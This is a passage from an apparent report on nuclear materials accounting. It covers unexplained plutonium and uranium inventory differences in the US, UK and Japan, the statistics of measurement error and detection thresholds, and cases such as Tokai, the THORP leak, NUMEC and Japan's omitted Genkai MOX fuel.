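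The Department of Energy's figure for 2009 was 3 tonnes lower. The next table counts the waste in New Mexico under the sites that shipped it, so readers can compare the two sets.

| Origin of the waste | Department, 2009 (tonnes) | Alvarez (tonnes) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford | 2.5 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Rocky Flats (shipped directly) | 3.5 | 3.8 | 0.3 |
| Idaho, including old Rocky Flats drums | 1.9 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
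| All other sites | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| **Total** | **9.7** | **12.7** | **3.0** |

The disagreement is concentrated in a few entries. In Idaho, most of it comes from plutonium in granulated high-level waste, for which the 1996 figure was 72 kg and Alvarez gives 771 kg. At Hanford, he counts 1,965 kg of plutonium in solid waste bound for New Mexico, while the department listed 928 kg as shipped or in storage. The two estimates for Los Alamos nearly agree, at a little over 800 kg, which is further reason to doubt the 1,375 kg that campaign groups had attributed to the laboratory.

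If Alvarez's total of 12.7 tonnes of plutonium in waste is right, the United States made about 2.4 percent more plutonium than it declared. The government declared that it had acquired 111.7 tonnes by 2009. Subtracting the remaining stock and everything removed by tests, decay, reactor use and transfers, then adding 0.1 tonne for classified transactions and rounding, leaves at most 10.2 tonnes that can be in waste or missing. The department's figure of 9.7 tonnes in waste is within that limit, but Alvarez's exceeds it by 2.5 tonnes, which would turn the inventory difference into a large gain.

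The summary from the Institute for Policy Studies estimates that production was understated by between 0.4 and 3 tonnes, but it also gives the best reason to doubt that production was understated at all, which is that sites other than Rocky Flats may have reclassified some of their stock as waste. Alvarez's figure of 7.9 tonnes for New Mexico includes waste that had not yet arrived there. If some of that waste was still in the guarded stock in 2009, the calculation above counts it twice. In the journal paper, he concluded only that the production estimate might have to go up slightly.

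Press coverage was less careful. The New York Times' *Analysis Triples U.S. Plutonium Waste Figures* (2010) put the waste at 11.7 tonnes and total plutonium produced and acquired at close to 120 tonnes. A total that high requires counting nearly all the extra waste as extra production, although several tonnes of it had come out of the declared stock. The newspaper also attributed the 1996 figure of 3.9 tonnes to Hanford alone, when it covered nine sites. Alvarez told the newspaper that he did not think "anybody stole anything". Von Hippel, the Princeton physicist, warned in the article that errors in the 1996 figures could complicate negotiations with Russia and others over destroying bomb material.

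Inés Triay, the assistant secretary responsible for the clean-up, did not dispute Alvarez's analysis and told the newspaper that decisions would rest on systematic sampling, which had not yet begun. *Pu Waste & Hanford* (2010), an Arms Control Wonk blog post that criticizes the paper for relying on too many estimates, quotes a department email saying that a board of government scientists was reviewing Alvarez's numbers. The department mentioned neither the board nor Alvarez in its 2012 update. Alvarez's institute, the Institute for Policy Studies, later claimed in *Two Years After IPS Study, Department of Energy Moves to Dispose Plutonium* that the study had "compelled" the government to revisit its accounts. The timing makes some influence plausible, though the department already had the Idaho figures in 1995.

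### Mistakes in the corrected account

The 2012 update contains new errors. In the 1996 balance, the Department of Energy listed 0.7 tonnes transferred to foreign countries and 0.1 to US industry, while the 1994 column of the update lists 0.1 and 0.7. The older version is right, because the shipments that the department described country by country in 1996 add up to about 750 kg, including 575 kg to Euratom countries. Someone evidently swapped the two rows. The swap does not affect the total, but an inspector comparing the two declarations would find that the United States had apparently withdrawn its claim to have exported 600 kg of plutonium, enough for 75 weapons by the IAEA's measure.

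The department also described the revision of the Rocky Flats waste figure as a 330 percent increase. The new figure is 331 percent of the old one, so the increase is 231 percent.

People who copy a published table seldom check it against an older one, and later publications repeated both mistakes. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United States releases an update of its plutonium inventory* repeated the 330 percent figure. Allender, Beams and two colleagues reprinted the swapped rows in *Tracking Surplus Plutonium from Weapons to Disposition*, although all four worked for the National Nuclear Security Administration, its Savannah River laboratory or a contractor.

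Allender and colleagues also extended the official tracking to 2012 and found that the guarded stock and the waste accounts together were enough to locate the plutonium that had been in stock at the end of 1994. This is reassuring about the period since then, when sites recorded each transfer to waste as it happened. It does not help with the older gap, because the missing plutonium was by definition not in the 1994 stock.

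Their paper also describes a harmless delay that could look bad to an inspector. The United States sends the IAEA an annual statement of its civil and surplus plutonium. The statement for the end of 2011 showed 4.6 tonnes less separated plutonium than the year before. Most of the drop came from officials subtracting, all at once, 4.4 tonnes that sites had been sending to waste since the late 1990s. Until then, the statements had included plutonium that was already buried.

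### How much of the gap remains

The Department of Energy estimated that waste contained 9.7 tonnes of plutonium, 1.9 tonnes more than the 7.8 it deducted in its balance. About 0.2 tonnes of the extra came from the Navy and private companies and was never part of the account. The other 1.7 consists of 0.8 from the Rocky Flats drums and 0.9 from Hanford, including the 0.4 that the department had been unable to explain in 1996. If all 1.7 tonnes had once been recorded in the account, the inventory difference would drop from 2.4 to 0.7 tonnes. If Hanford had never recorded producing any of its 0.9 tonnes, the difference would be 1.6 tonnes. The true figure probably lies between these, since some of Hanford's waste came from separated plutonium and some did not.

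Of the original 2.8 tonnes, clean-up crews recovered 0.4, and another 0.8 to 1.7 is probably in waste whose contents the sites had underestimated. The department took a similar view, that understated removals to waste appear to explain "a large portion" of what was left. Unrecorded removals look like the main cause, but only the recovered plutonium has been through the ordinary accounts. The estimate for the drums is reconstructed from records, and the one for the tanks relies partly on models. Even the lower remainder, 0.7 tonnes, is nearly ninety significant quantities, and the department took between fifteen and fifty years to learn what it did about the rest.

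## How measurement errors add up in plutonium plants

The clean-up of the weapons sites suggested that much of the US gap was plutonium in waste that nobody had recorded properly. An independent test is to calculate how large a gap ordinary measurement error should have produced. The Department of Energy listed the scatter in repeated weighings as one cause of the gap, and scatter does add up over fifty years, though more slowly than one might expect.

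### From single readings to the inventory difference

A simple model splits the error in any reading into two parts:

reading = true amount × (1 + random error + systematic error)

*Random error* changes from one reading to the next. For example, repeated weighings of the same container may differ by a gram or so. *Systematic error* stays the same across readings, for instance because a technician calibrated the scale with a reference weight that was slightly too light. Accountants express the likely size of either error as a *standard deviation*. About two-thirds of errors are smaller than one standard deviation, and about 95 percent are smaller than two. IAEA statisticians also allow for short-term systematic error, which stays fixed for a while and then changes, for example when staff recalibrate an instrument.

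The inventory difference, or MUF, combines four measured quantities. If their errors are unrelated, the squares of the standard deviations add:

σ²(MUF) = σ²(opening stock) + σ²(receipts) + σ²(removals) + σ²(physical inventory)

Errors in removals and the closing stock add as much uncertainty as errors in receipts and the opening stock, even though the balance subtracts those two terms, because an error in either direction moves the result. Take a plant that receives about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and ships out nearly as much. Suppose the standard deviation is 60 kg for receipts, 52 kg for removals and 5 kg for each of the two stocks. The squares are 3,600, 2,704, 25 and 25, and the square root of their sum, about 80 kg, is the standard deviation of the balance. That is less than the 122 kg the four figures add up to, because unrelated errors partly offset each other. Measuring both stocks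 perfectly would only reduce the balance's standard deviation to 79 kg.

The formula changes if two terms share an error. If one instrument reads 1 percent high on everything that enters and leaves, a plant that takes in 8,000 kg and ships 7,950 will record 8,080 and 8,029.5. The books then show 50.5 kg left instead of 50, because the 80 kg error in the input nearly cancels the 79.5 kg error in the output. Measuring input and output by the same method can therefore make a balance more accurate. This is difficult in reprocessing plants, which dissolve used reactor fuel in acid and extract the plutonium, because the plutonium arrives in fuel rods and leaves as a powder.

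### How large a loss inspectors can detect

Inspectors who see a positive MUF have to decide whether it is too large to be measurement error. If they accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and the standard deviation is 80 kg, they set the alarm threshold at 1.645 standard deviations, or 132 kg. When no plutonium is missing, the MUF will exceed that threshold in one year out of twenty.

A real loss of 132 kg would trigger the alarm only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to push the result below the threshold as above it. For a loss to trigger the alarm 95 percent of the time, it has to be 1.645 standard deviations larger, or 3.29 in total. This is usually rounded to 3.3, which at this plant is 264 kg, or 33 significant quantities.

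| Plutonium actually missing in a year (kg) | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 8 | 6% |
| 80 | 26% |
| 132 | 50% |
| 264 | 95% |

A theft of one significant quantity, 8 kg, barely changes the chance of an alarm. To detect it 95 percent of the time, the plant would need a measurement error with a standard deviation of 2.4 kg, or 0.03 percent of the plutonium it handles. If the plant halved its error from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, the smallest loss it could detect that reliably would still be 132 kg.

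Critics have made this point about the IAEA for decades. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* traces it to a 1990 paper by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who blamed technical and political obstacles for the agency's difficulties at plants that handle bulk material. Teaching slides from Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) repeat the claim that many bombs' worth of material could go unaccounted for. They attribute the low expectations partly to the IAEA's model agreement, which requires inspectors to avoid hampering a country's nuclear industry.

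The example of 8 tonnes is realistic for a large plant. According to WISE, an anti-nuclear network, Japan's Rokkasho plant could separate around nine tonnes a year at full capacity, and the IAEA would have trouble detecting the loss of 1 percent of that. If the measurement error were 1 percent, a 90 kg loss would equal one standard deviation, and an annual balance would miss it about three times in four.

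### Near-real-time accounting

The main technical remedy is to draw up balances much more often. Under *near-real-time accounting*, operators estimate the plutonium inside a running plant every week or so, instead of waiting until they shut it down and clean it out. Suppose the 8-tonne plant does this 40 times a year. Each balance then covers 200 kg, and a 1 percent error is 2 kg. If the whole theft happens between two balances, inspectors can detect a loss of 6.6 kg by the same 3.3 rule, which is less than one significant quantity.

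That figure is too optimistic. Forty tests a year at a 5 percent false alarm rate would produce two false alarms a year. To keep the risk at 5 percent for the whole year, the threshold for each test has to rise to about 3 standard deviations, which raises the detectable loss to 9.3 kg. This calculation also leaves out errors in estimating how much plutonium is inside the running equipment. In computer simulations of reprocessing plants, frequent balances reduced the detectable loss by a factor of 10 to 20 under certain operating conditions. For the 8-tonne plant, this would bring it down to between 13 and 26 kg.

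The improvement is smaller against a thief who takes a little at a time. If someone removes 1 kg between each pair of balances, no single result looks unusual, and inspectors have to add up the year's balances. If the 1 percent error is random, the 40 errors partly cancel. The standard deviation for the year is then about 13 kg, and inspectors can detect a total loss of 42 kg. If the error is systematic, the yearly standard deviation is 80 kg again and the detectable loss is 264 kg, however often the plant draws up a balance.

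The Japanese government gives a different reply, that inspectors also rely on seals and surveillance. *Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory (as at 2004)*, by the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, reports this argument but answers that material balances remain the core of IAEA safeguards. The government's reply is reasonable for a modern plant where inspectors are always present. It doesn't help with old accounts like the American one, because surveillance can't be added to past operations.

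### Fifty years of random and systematic error

US government production reactors made 103.4 tonnes of plutonium. Spread evenly over fifty yearly balances, that is 2.07 tonnes a year, and a 1 percent error in one year's balance is about 21 kg.

If the errors are random, their squares add as before, so after *n* years the standard deviation is 21 kg times the square root of *n*. A systematic error repeats every year in the same direction, so after *n* years the standard deviation is 21 kg times *n*. If staff recalibrate every five years and each recalibration leaves a new, unrelated bias, the standard deviation falls between these two values.

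| Years of accounts | Random error (kg) | New bias every five years (kg) | Constant bias (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| 10 | 65 | 146 | 207 |
| 50 | 146 | 327 | 1,034 |

A random error of 1 percent in each yearly balance would leave a gap of about 0.15 tonnes after fifty years, and a constant bias of the same size would leave about 1 tonne. The declared gap of 2.8 tonnes is 19 times the random figure. For the declared gap to be within two standard deviations of zero, the random error in each yearly balance would have to be nearly 10 percent. To produce the whole gap, a constant bias would have to be 2.7 percent, in the direction that makes plutonium appear missing.

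This model is crude because production was very uneven and weapons plants measured the same plutonium more than once. If the reactors had made all the plutonium in 25 equal years, the random error would rise to 0.21 tonnes. If every kilogram had instead passed through four separate balances of this kind, the model's original estimate of random error would double to about 0.3 tonnes. Both figures are far below 2.8 tonnes. Repeated measurement could in principle make systematic error that large, since four constant biases of 1 percent in the same direction would add up to about 4 tonnes. But there is no obvious reason why separate plants would all have been biased the same way.

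The gap must therefore come mostly from biased measurements or from plutonium that left the stock without a correct entry. The two overlap in waste, because when an instrument reads low on waste drums, some of the plutonium removed in them goes unrecorded. Telling the two apart, or ruling out theft, takes evidence from outside the balance, such as the plutonium that clean-up crews later found.

Yearly differences that change sign suggest random error, while a run of shortfalls would be more worrying even if each one were small. British plants have produced MUF figures since 1977. British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), which then ran the plants, told the news site edie that some years show gains and others losses. The UK Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Inventory differences at UK civil nuclear sites in 2016/17* attributes most of the differences to the uncertainty of many measurements in complex processes.

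### Tokai's missing 206 kg

Japan had a gap of this kind at its first reprocessing plant, at Tokai, northeast of Tokyo. In January 2003 the science ministry announced that the plant had extracted 206 kg less plutonium than it should have since it began operating in 1977, as reported in The Japan Times' *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short* (2003). The plant had processed 1,003 tons of used fuel and extracted 6.9 tonnes of plutonium, so the shortfall was about 3 percent. The ministry denied that anyone had illicitly removed plutonium.

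The 206 kg was the gap between the plutonium that operators calculated was in the fuel and the amount the plant extracted. The ministry blamed the difficulty of estimating how much plutonium forms in a reactor, which the US production sites also faced. By April the ministry had reduced the unexplained amount to 59 kg, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003).

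| Where the 206 kg went, according to the ministry | kg |
|---|---|
| Into high-level liquid waste, some of it since turned into glass | 106 |
| Decay of short-lived isotopes in storage | 29 |
| Probably stuck in discarded fuel tubes | 12 |
| Still unexplained | 59 |

The liquid waste is the best-supported item, because inspectors had found signs of it years earlier. UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* reports that the IAEA agreed with Japan in 1996 to take random samples of the waste going into the storage tanks. By 1998 the results differed from the operator's declarations, and Japanese and IAEA specialists then worked on better ways to prepare and analyze the samples. The agency said it remained confident that nobody had diverted nuclear material from the plant, and that it expected the corrected amounts to match its own data. The explanation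 for the fuel tubes is weaker, since the ministry said only that the plutonium was "probably" there.

If the plant had made 25 equal yearly balances, a random error of 1 percent would have produced a gap of about 14 kg, and a constant bias of the same size would have produced one of about 69 kg. The original gap of 206 kg was three times what that bias would produce, and most of the excess turned out to be plutonium in waste. The remaining 59 kg is 0.9 percent of the plutonium extracted, so a bias of ordinary size could account for all of it, but it is also more than seven significant quantities.

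A separate case at Tokai involved holdup, which is material that stays behind in equipment. In May 1994 Japanese officials confirmed that about 70 kg of plutonium had accumulated as dust inside 17 glove boxes on a production line for reactor fuel, according to Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994). The newsletter, which campaigns against nuclear power, calls the site the reprocessing plant, but the dust was in the line that made new fuel. A spokesman for the state-funded company that ran the line said, "We never expected so much plutonium would remain stuck in the production line."

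Holdup averaged about 4 kg per glove box, or half a significant quantity. Statistical tests on scales would not have predicted this, because each reading could be accurate while the physical inventory still missed the dust. Holdup can also keep growing as long as a line runs without a thorough cleaning.

### The leak at Sellafield

At the Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP) at Sellafield, in northwest England, accountants were right that material was missing, but staff thought the numbers were wrong. *The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant at Sellafield* (Burrows, Phillips and Milliken, 2006) describes the accounts from the operating company's side. When fuel arrived, staff calculated its uranium and plutonium content from reactor records. After dissolving it in acid, they measured the content by weighing and sampling the solution in large accountancy tanks. The gap between the two figures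 is the *shipper-receiver difference*. At least every six months, the operators also stopped the plant and compared the physical inventory of each section with its books. The two had to agree within a margin that staff calculated from the accuracy of the individual measurements.

In the summer of 2004 the shipper-receiver difference for one batch of fuel was 0.59 percent, outside the normal range of ±0.45 percent. (Modern Power Systems, which reports the figures from the company's inquiry, gives the date as August 2005, but the company had already found the leak by then.) If the normal range covered 95 percent of results, chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in a hundred batches. Safeguards staff were not concerned. In March 2005 the difference reached 3 percent. An independent check confirmed it, but staff attributed it to a mistake in a complicated calculation and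 carried on. The difference was 3.9 percent on 13 April and 9 percent the next day.

A camera inspection on 20 April found 83,000 liters of dissolved fuel on the floor of a sealed concrete cell. The liquid held 22 tonnes of uranium and about 160 kg of plutonium, or twenty significant quantities, according to the safety regulator's report as given in World Nuclear News' *Thorp report calls for sustained excellence*. The US Department of Energy's safety bulletin gives 19 tonnes, mostly uranium. A pipe feeding one of the accountancy tanks had cracked, probably in mid-2004, and broken completely around January 2005. The steel-lined cell contained the liquid, and the operators later pumped it out.

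There had been other warnings. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005), samples from the cell's drainage sumps contained uranium in November 2004 and February 2005, and the company's investigators found no evidence that anyone acted on the results. The sump's level gauge had set off more than a hundred false alarms in nine months, and operators had looked into two. Staff believed that a modern plant with welded pipes could not lose so much material, so they assumed the discrepancy was a paperwork error.

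Attempts to get a more accurate balance had helped to break the pipe. The accountancy tanks hung from the roof so that operators could weigh them. Designers had removed the blocks that stopped the tanks swaying, relying on calculations that assumed operators would stir only full tanks, for three hours at a time. From 1996 the operators stirred for longer, and stirred partly filled tanks, to see if this would improve the measurements of uranium and plutonium. The tanks swayed more, and the pipe eventually cracked from fatigue.

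Frequent accounting made the leak easier to detect. THORP had processed more than 5,700 tonnes of fuel in about ten years. At the proportion of plutonium in the leaked liquid, that is roughly 4 tonnes of plutonium a year, so the 160 kg was about 4 percent of the annual amount. In the balance for a single batch of fuel, the gap reached 9 percent.

In February 2005, while the pipe was leaking, it emerged that a separate 29.6 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for at Sellafield in the 2003/04 financial year. British officials said this was not unusual and was within international standards for measurement accuracy, according to The Irish Times' *'Missing' Sellafield plutonium is auditing error, says UK*. They may well have been right about that figure, since the financial year ended before the leak began.

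In February 2006 the European Commission, which runs nuclear safeguards in EU countries, formally warned the operator. *Decision 2006/626* (2006) covered whether accounting and reporting were adequate across Sellafield, including THORP, and explicitly did not find that anyone had lost or diverted nuclear material. The Commission told edie that the 30 kg gap had not directly prompted the warning.

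### The disputed uranium at Apollo

In 1965 a routine inventory by the Atomic Energy Commission found a large shortage of highly enriched uranium at a fuel factory in Apollo, Pennsylvania. No one has settled what happened to the missing uranium. The Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC) ran the plant and processed uranium that it leased from the government. Highly enriched uranium is rich in uranium-235, the isotope that makes a bomb possible, and the IAEA's significant quantity for it is 25 kg of uranium-235.

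Published figures for the shortage vary because they cover different periods and different kinds of loss. The commission concluded that 178 kg of uranium-235 had gone missing since the plant opened, and that known processing losses explained all but 93.8 kg. That remainder is the "over 200 pounds" in the Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Report on the 1965 NUMEC Affair Declassified* (2010). Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, put the cumulative losses at about 260 kg by the end of 1966, or 1.2 percent of receipts. The final figure, after the plant closed and crews dismantled it, was 337 kg.

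The suspicion is that someone sent some of the uranium to Israel for its nuclear weapons program. Mattson, who also wrote a book arguing that the uranium was stolen, makes the fullest case in *The NUMEC Affair*, a collection of declassified documents. The evidence that depends least on the plant's accounts comes from samples that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) reportedly took near Dimona, Israel's nuclear site. The samples reportedly contained uranium enriched to 97.7 percent. Mattson argues that only one American plant made uranium of that kind, exclusively for naval reactor fuel, and that NUMEC processed it. In April 1968 the CIA's director asked the attorney general to investigate Zalman Shapiro, NUMEC's president, who had a joint venture with Israel's atomic energy commission and contacts with its intelligence officers. In 1980 a former employee told the FBI that one night in early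 1965 he saw armed strangers loading canisters onto a truck, with papers for a ship to Israel.

NUMEC paid for the missing uranium but later disputed the government's calculations, maintaining that other processing losses could explain the roughly 100 kg shortfall. The Atomic Energy Commission said it had no evidence of theft, and after several FBI investigations the Justice Department chose not to prosecute Shapiro. A local newspaper report, *Nuclear material doled out 'like it was candy' 50 years ago* (Thomas, 2017), suggests that the uranium may be in the company's old waste dump and that digging up the dump may be the only way to find out.

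Each side's evidence has a weakness. The public record of the Dimona samples is second-hand, mainly a former commission chairman's diary and accounts from officials. The CIA has not released its data or named the laboratory. The journalist Seymour Hersh wrote that investigators had acknowledged no meaningful correlation between the traces and NUMEC's uranium, but Mattson disputes this. The witness described the truck fifteen years later, and the plant's later owner had fired him. On the other side, the commission's statement that it had no evidence of theft carries little weight, because there is no sign that it or the FBI looked for any when the shortage came to light. FBI agents interviewed Shapiro in 1966 without asking about the missing uranium. Commission staff had told their superiors that year that the accounting system was based on a presumption of honesty and might not reveal a deliberate,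 systematic diversion.

The size of the gap does not show what caused it. NUMEC's losses of 260 kg were 1.2 percent of the uranium it received, so it received about 22 tonnes. If that was spread equally over eight years, a random error of 1 percent each year would leave a gap of about 77 kg. Random error is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a constant bias or unmeasured waste of 1.2 percent would be enough. Hanford's gap was proportionally larger, at 1.9 percent of production, but Hanford had to calculate its production, whereas NUMEC could weigh its uranium on arrival. NUMEC's loss rate was much higher on one contract, for a nuclear rocket program, where it lost 61 kg, or 6 percent.

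The timing suggests that processing caused at least part of the shortage. The cumulative shortage rose from 178 to 269 kg within three years, while government auditors were examining the plant and a thief would have had good reason to stop. Part of the 93.8 kg, which is nearly four significant quantities, could still have been stolen earlier. Mattson calls the evidence for diversion "strong but not incontrovertible". A better calculation of the plant's measurement error would still be consistent with both explanations, so the evidence that could settle the question is in CIA files and the waste dump.

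## Other historical accounts, and how outsiders can check them

After its 1996 plutonium report, the US Department of Energy wrote a similar account of its highly enriched uranium. Britain published an account of its military plutonium in 2000 and one of its military uranium in 2006. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, an independent group of arms control experts from seventeen countries, reported in its *Global Fissile Material Report 2010* that no other nuclear-armed state had declared its military stocks.

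The Department of Energy's draft account of American uranium, *Highly Enriched Uranium* (2001), is dated January 2001, but the department withheld it. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists requested it under the Freedom of Information Act. A letter to him from the U.S. Department of Energy (2006) recounts that the department refused to release any of it in January 2005 and that he won part of his appeal two months later. A copy became public in 2006 with some figures deleted.

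| Account | Total acquired (tonnes) | Unexplained difference (tonnes) | Stock compared with the books | Share of total | Gaps in the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US plutonium, 1944–1994 | 111.4 | 2.8 | Less | 2.5% | Many early records survive only as summaries |
| US highly enriched uranium, 1945–1996 (uranium-235 only) | 864.4 | 3.2 | Less | 0.4% | Blending data missing before 1976 |
| UK plutonium at Aldermaston, 1952–1999 | 16.8 | 0.29 | More | 1.7% | Early transfer documents destroyed |

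### The US uranium account

The US difference of 3.2 tonnes is uranium-235, not total uranium, and equals nearly 130 significant quantities. As a share of all the material acquired, it is about a sixth as large as the plutonium difference. This is partly because the uranium account starts with a finished product that plants could weigh and sample, while the plutonium account starts with a calculation of reactor output.

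The account also leaves out the enrichment cascades, the chains of equipment that raise the proportion of uranium-235 step by step. The U.S. Department of Energy reports their inventory differences separately, because only a small fraction of the uranium inside them was highly enriched at any time and nobody could work out how much of the difference came from that fraction. The 3.2 tonnes therefore excludes any material that went missing inside the cascades.

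The department published the difference for each site, and these figures show how much a national total can conceal.

| Site | Shortfall (kg of uranium-235) |
|---|---|
| Y-12 weapons plant, Tennessee | 1,017 |
| Portsmouth enrichment plant, Ohio | 353 |
| NUMEC, Apollo | 345 |
| Nuclear Fuel Services | 325 |
| Rocky Flats | 308 |
| All other sites with shortfalls | 1,244 |
| Savannah River | −422 (a gain) |
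| Two other sites with gains | −15 |
| **Net total** | **3,155** |

Adding the gains to the shortfalls, instead of subtracting them, gives a total of 4,029 kg, 28 percent more than the net figure. This total still understates the errors, because gains and shortfalls from different years at the same site have already cancelled out.

Savannah River finished with 422 kg more uranium-235 than its books showed, about 17 significant quantities. The department did not explain this gain. One possible cause is an error in the amount of uranium-235 the site's reactors consumed, which operators had to calculate. They put it at 51 tonnes, and an overestimate of about 0.8 percent would make the books 422 kg too low.

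The list also shows that Nuclear Fuel Services, another private company that processed government uranium, had a shortfall almost as large as the disputed one at NUMEC, though a fair comparison would require knowing how much uranium each company processed. Private companies together account for 1.5 tonnes, about half of the national difference. Their shortfalls averaged about 60 kg a year before 1968 and about 20 kg a year afterwards, once the Atomic Energy Commission had imposed accounting rules on them. Better accounting probably helped, but a change in the amount of uranium they handled could also have reduced the shortfalls.

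The department thinks the differences do not average out to zero because small amounts of uranium leave unmeasured in waste and build up year after year. The same seems to have happened with plutonium.

The U.S. Department of Energy could not draw up a balance for total uranium, which includes isotopes other than uranium-235. When it tried, it calculated a stock of 731.1 tonnes but actually had 740.7. It attributed the extra 9.6 tonnes to the Y-12 plant, where workers had blended highly enriched uranium with less enriched material. Blending adds to the total weight but adds very little uranium-235, and the plant's figures for blending before 1976 were not available. The real gap is probably larger, because the calculation leaves out the inventory difference, which the department had only for uranium-235. The 3.2 tonnes of missing uranium-235 mean at least 3.2 tonnes of missing uranium, and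 deducting that from the calculated stock would widen the surplus to at least 12.8 tonnes.

The uranium-235 balance, by contrast, matched the actual stock of 620.3 tonnes to the nearest tenth of a tonne. That is closer than the records justify. The department admitted that staff had used judgment to adapt records that others had compiled for other purposes, so some of the agreement may come from those judgments or from luck.

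Outsiders cannot repeat the calculation because the department deleted the figures for total removals, transfers abroad and classified transactions. The published figures imply that transfers abroad and classified transactions together removed a net 32.2 tonnes. Published civil exports account for 18.6 tonnes of that. The other 13.6 tonnes are secret, more than four times the inventory difference that readers would want to check.

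### Britain's extra plutonium

Britain's plutonium account covers only what entered and left Aldermaston, the site in southern England that makes the country's nuclear warheads. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Plutonium and Aldermaston* puts receipts up to March 1999 at 16.83 tonnes and removals at 13.61, so 3.22 tonnes should have been left. The audited stock was 3.51 tonnes. The ministry calls the extra 0.29 tonnes a positive inventory difference because British accountants subtract the recorded stock from the physical stock. American accountants subtract the other way, as this report has done so far, which gives −0.29 tonnes.

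The ministry did not try to trace the plutonium back to the reactors that made it. Nobody had been required to keep records linking each load of reactor fuel to the plutonium extracted from it, and staff could not tell without an exhaustive search whether all the reactor records still existed. The account also leaves out 4.1 tonnes of non-weapon-grade military plutonium that had never left Sellafield.

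The ministry blamed the 0.29 tonnes mainly on poor records from the 1950s and early 1960s. Sellafield, which supplied most of the plutonium, had destroyed its early transfer documents but kept annual accounts, which the ministry considered good for the whole period. If those accounts are right, any missing receipts must have come from the smaller sources. Aldermaston recorded receiving 1.31 tonnes from three British research sites, 0.47 tonnes from the United States, and 0.37 tonnes from places that the surviving records do not identify. If another 0.29 tonnes went unrecorded, the records omitted about 12 percent of the plutonium that arrived from these sources.

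Mistakes in removals could also explain the excess. Until 1985 Aldermaston sent scrap and residues back to Sellafield, which recovered the plutonium and returned it. According to the records, these residues contained 3.93 tonnes of plutonium, but residues are hard to measure. If staff had overestimated the plutonium content by 7 percent, the books would have shown 0.29 tonnes too much leaving the site. The ministry did not suggest this explanation, but an error of that size in residues would not be unusual by the standards of the American plants.

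Underestimated waste, which seems to explain much of the American gap, would make the British discrepancy larger. Aldermaston recorded only 0.07 tonnes of plutonium in waste, or 0.4 percent of what it received, while the US weapons plants wrote off 3 percent. If Aldermaston had thrown away 0.2 tonnes, its books would have shown even less plutonium, and the unexplained excess would have grown to 0.42 tonnes.

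The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Nuclear Materials Balance*, a page on the annual figures from British civil plants, explains that a positive difference does not mean that somebody has found new material. That is reasonable for a few kilograms of measurement scatter. But at Aldermaston the ministry was sure of the stock and doubted the records, so the extra plutonium was real and its origin was undocumented. An inspector would want to know whether it had come from civil reactors, which would mean that the government had used civil plutonium for weapons. The ministry answered that, according to the records, Aldermaston had sent civil research sites 2.4 tonnes more than it received from them.

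That answer depends on the same incomplete records. *The United Kingdom's Defence Nuclear Weapons Programme*, the ministry's summary report, warns against overestimating what such accounts can contribute to disarmament. After eighteen months, the government concluded that no nuclear-armed state could ever account for all its material without error or doubt. It still thought the figures were useful because they showed that the declared stock was consistent with past production.

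In March 2006 the ministry published its account of military uranium, *Historical Accounting for UK Defence Highly Enriched Uranium*. The declared stock was 21.9 tonnes, a figure the defence secretary had already given Parliament (Hansard, 2002). The account is most useful for its description of the records, which the International Panel on Fissile Materials quotes at length. Many early records no longer existed. Some surviving records did not distinguish new uranium from recycled uranium, did not mention waste, or left out the unit of measurement. Others gave rounded quantities or no enrichment level.

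These faults can cause large errors even when nobody misreads an instrument. If 10 kg of uranium leaves a factory, returns as scrap, and leaves again after recycling, a clerk who cannot tell new uranium from recycled will count 20 kg. A ledger entry of 40 kg with no enrichment level could mean 8 kg of uranium-235 if the uranium was 20 percent enriched, or 37 kg if it was 93 percent enriched.

### Japan's 640 kg

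Japan left about 640 kg of plutonium out of two annual statements to the IAEA, although it knew exactly where the plutonium was. It was in new fuel for Genkai 3, a power reactor in southwestern Japan. The fuel was mixed oxide (MOX), a blend of plutonium and uranium oxides that some ordinary reactors can burn.

Operators loaded the fuel between 9 and 12 March 2011. The Fukushima disaster began on 11 March, and the reactor did not restart. In *An error in Japan's civilian plutonium declarations* (2014), the International Panel on Fissile Materials explains why Japan's figures for the end of 2011 and 2012 omitted the plutonium. Japan's statements had a category for unused fuel stored at reactor sites, but this fuel was inside the reactor. It was not used fuel either, because the reactor never ran with it, so it fit none of the categories. In March 2013 workers moved the unused fuel from the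 reactor to a pond at the site.

Masafumi Takubo, a member of the panel who runs a Japanese website on nuclear issues, discovered the omission, and the press reported it in June 2014. According to The Japan Times' *Japan failed to report 640 kg of nuclear fuel to IAEA* (2014), an official at the Japan Atomic Energy Commission, the government body that compiles the figures, said the fuel had been considered exempt because it was in an offline reactor. The Japan Times later reported that the commission maintained that fuel inside a reactor was "being used". Outside experts called the omission inappropriate and pointed out that 640 kg was enough for about 80 bombs. Hui Zhang, who studies China's nuclear policy, wrote that the news had raised concern in China and that Japanese officials described the omission as an honest error in interpreting the rules.

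The officials' explanation is believable. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *MOX fuel in Japan* (2014) notes that the statements are voluntary, under guidelines that nine countries adopted in 1997. They are separate from the confidential accounts that IAEA inspectors check. Japan would have gained nothing obvious by hiding fuel that it had openly imported for a power station. But the rule absurdly treated unused plutonium, which someone could still have extracted for weapons, as if the reactor had burned it.

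The commission put the fuel back in its next report, *The Status of Plutonium Management in Japan* (2014).

| Unused plutonium at commercial reactor sites | kg |
|---|---|
| Reported for the end of 2012 | 959 |
| Genkai fuel, back in the figures | 640 |
| Fuel delivered from Europe to another reactor in June 2013 | 901 |
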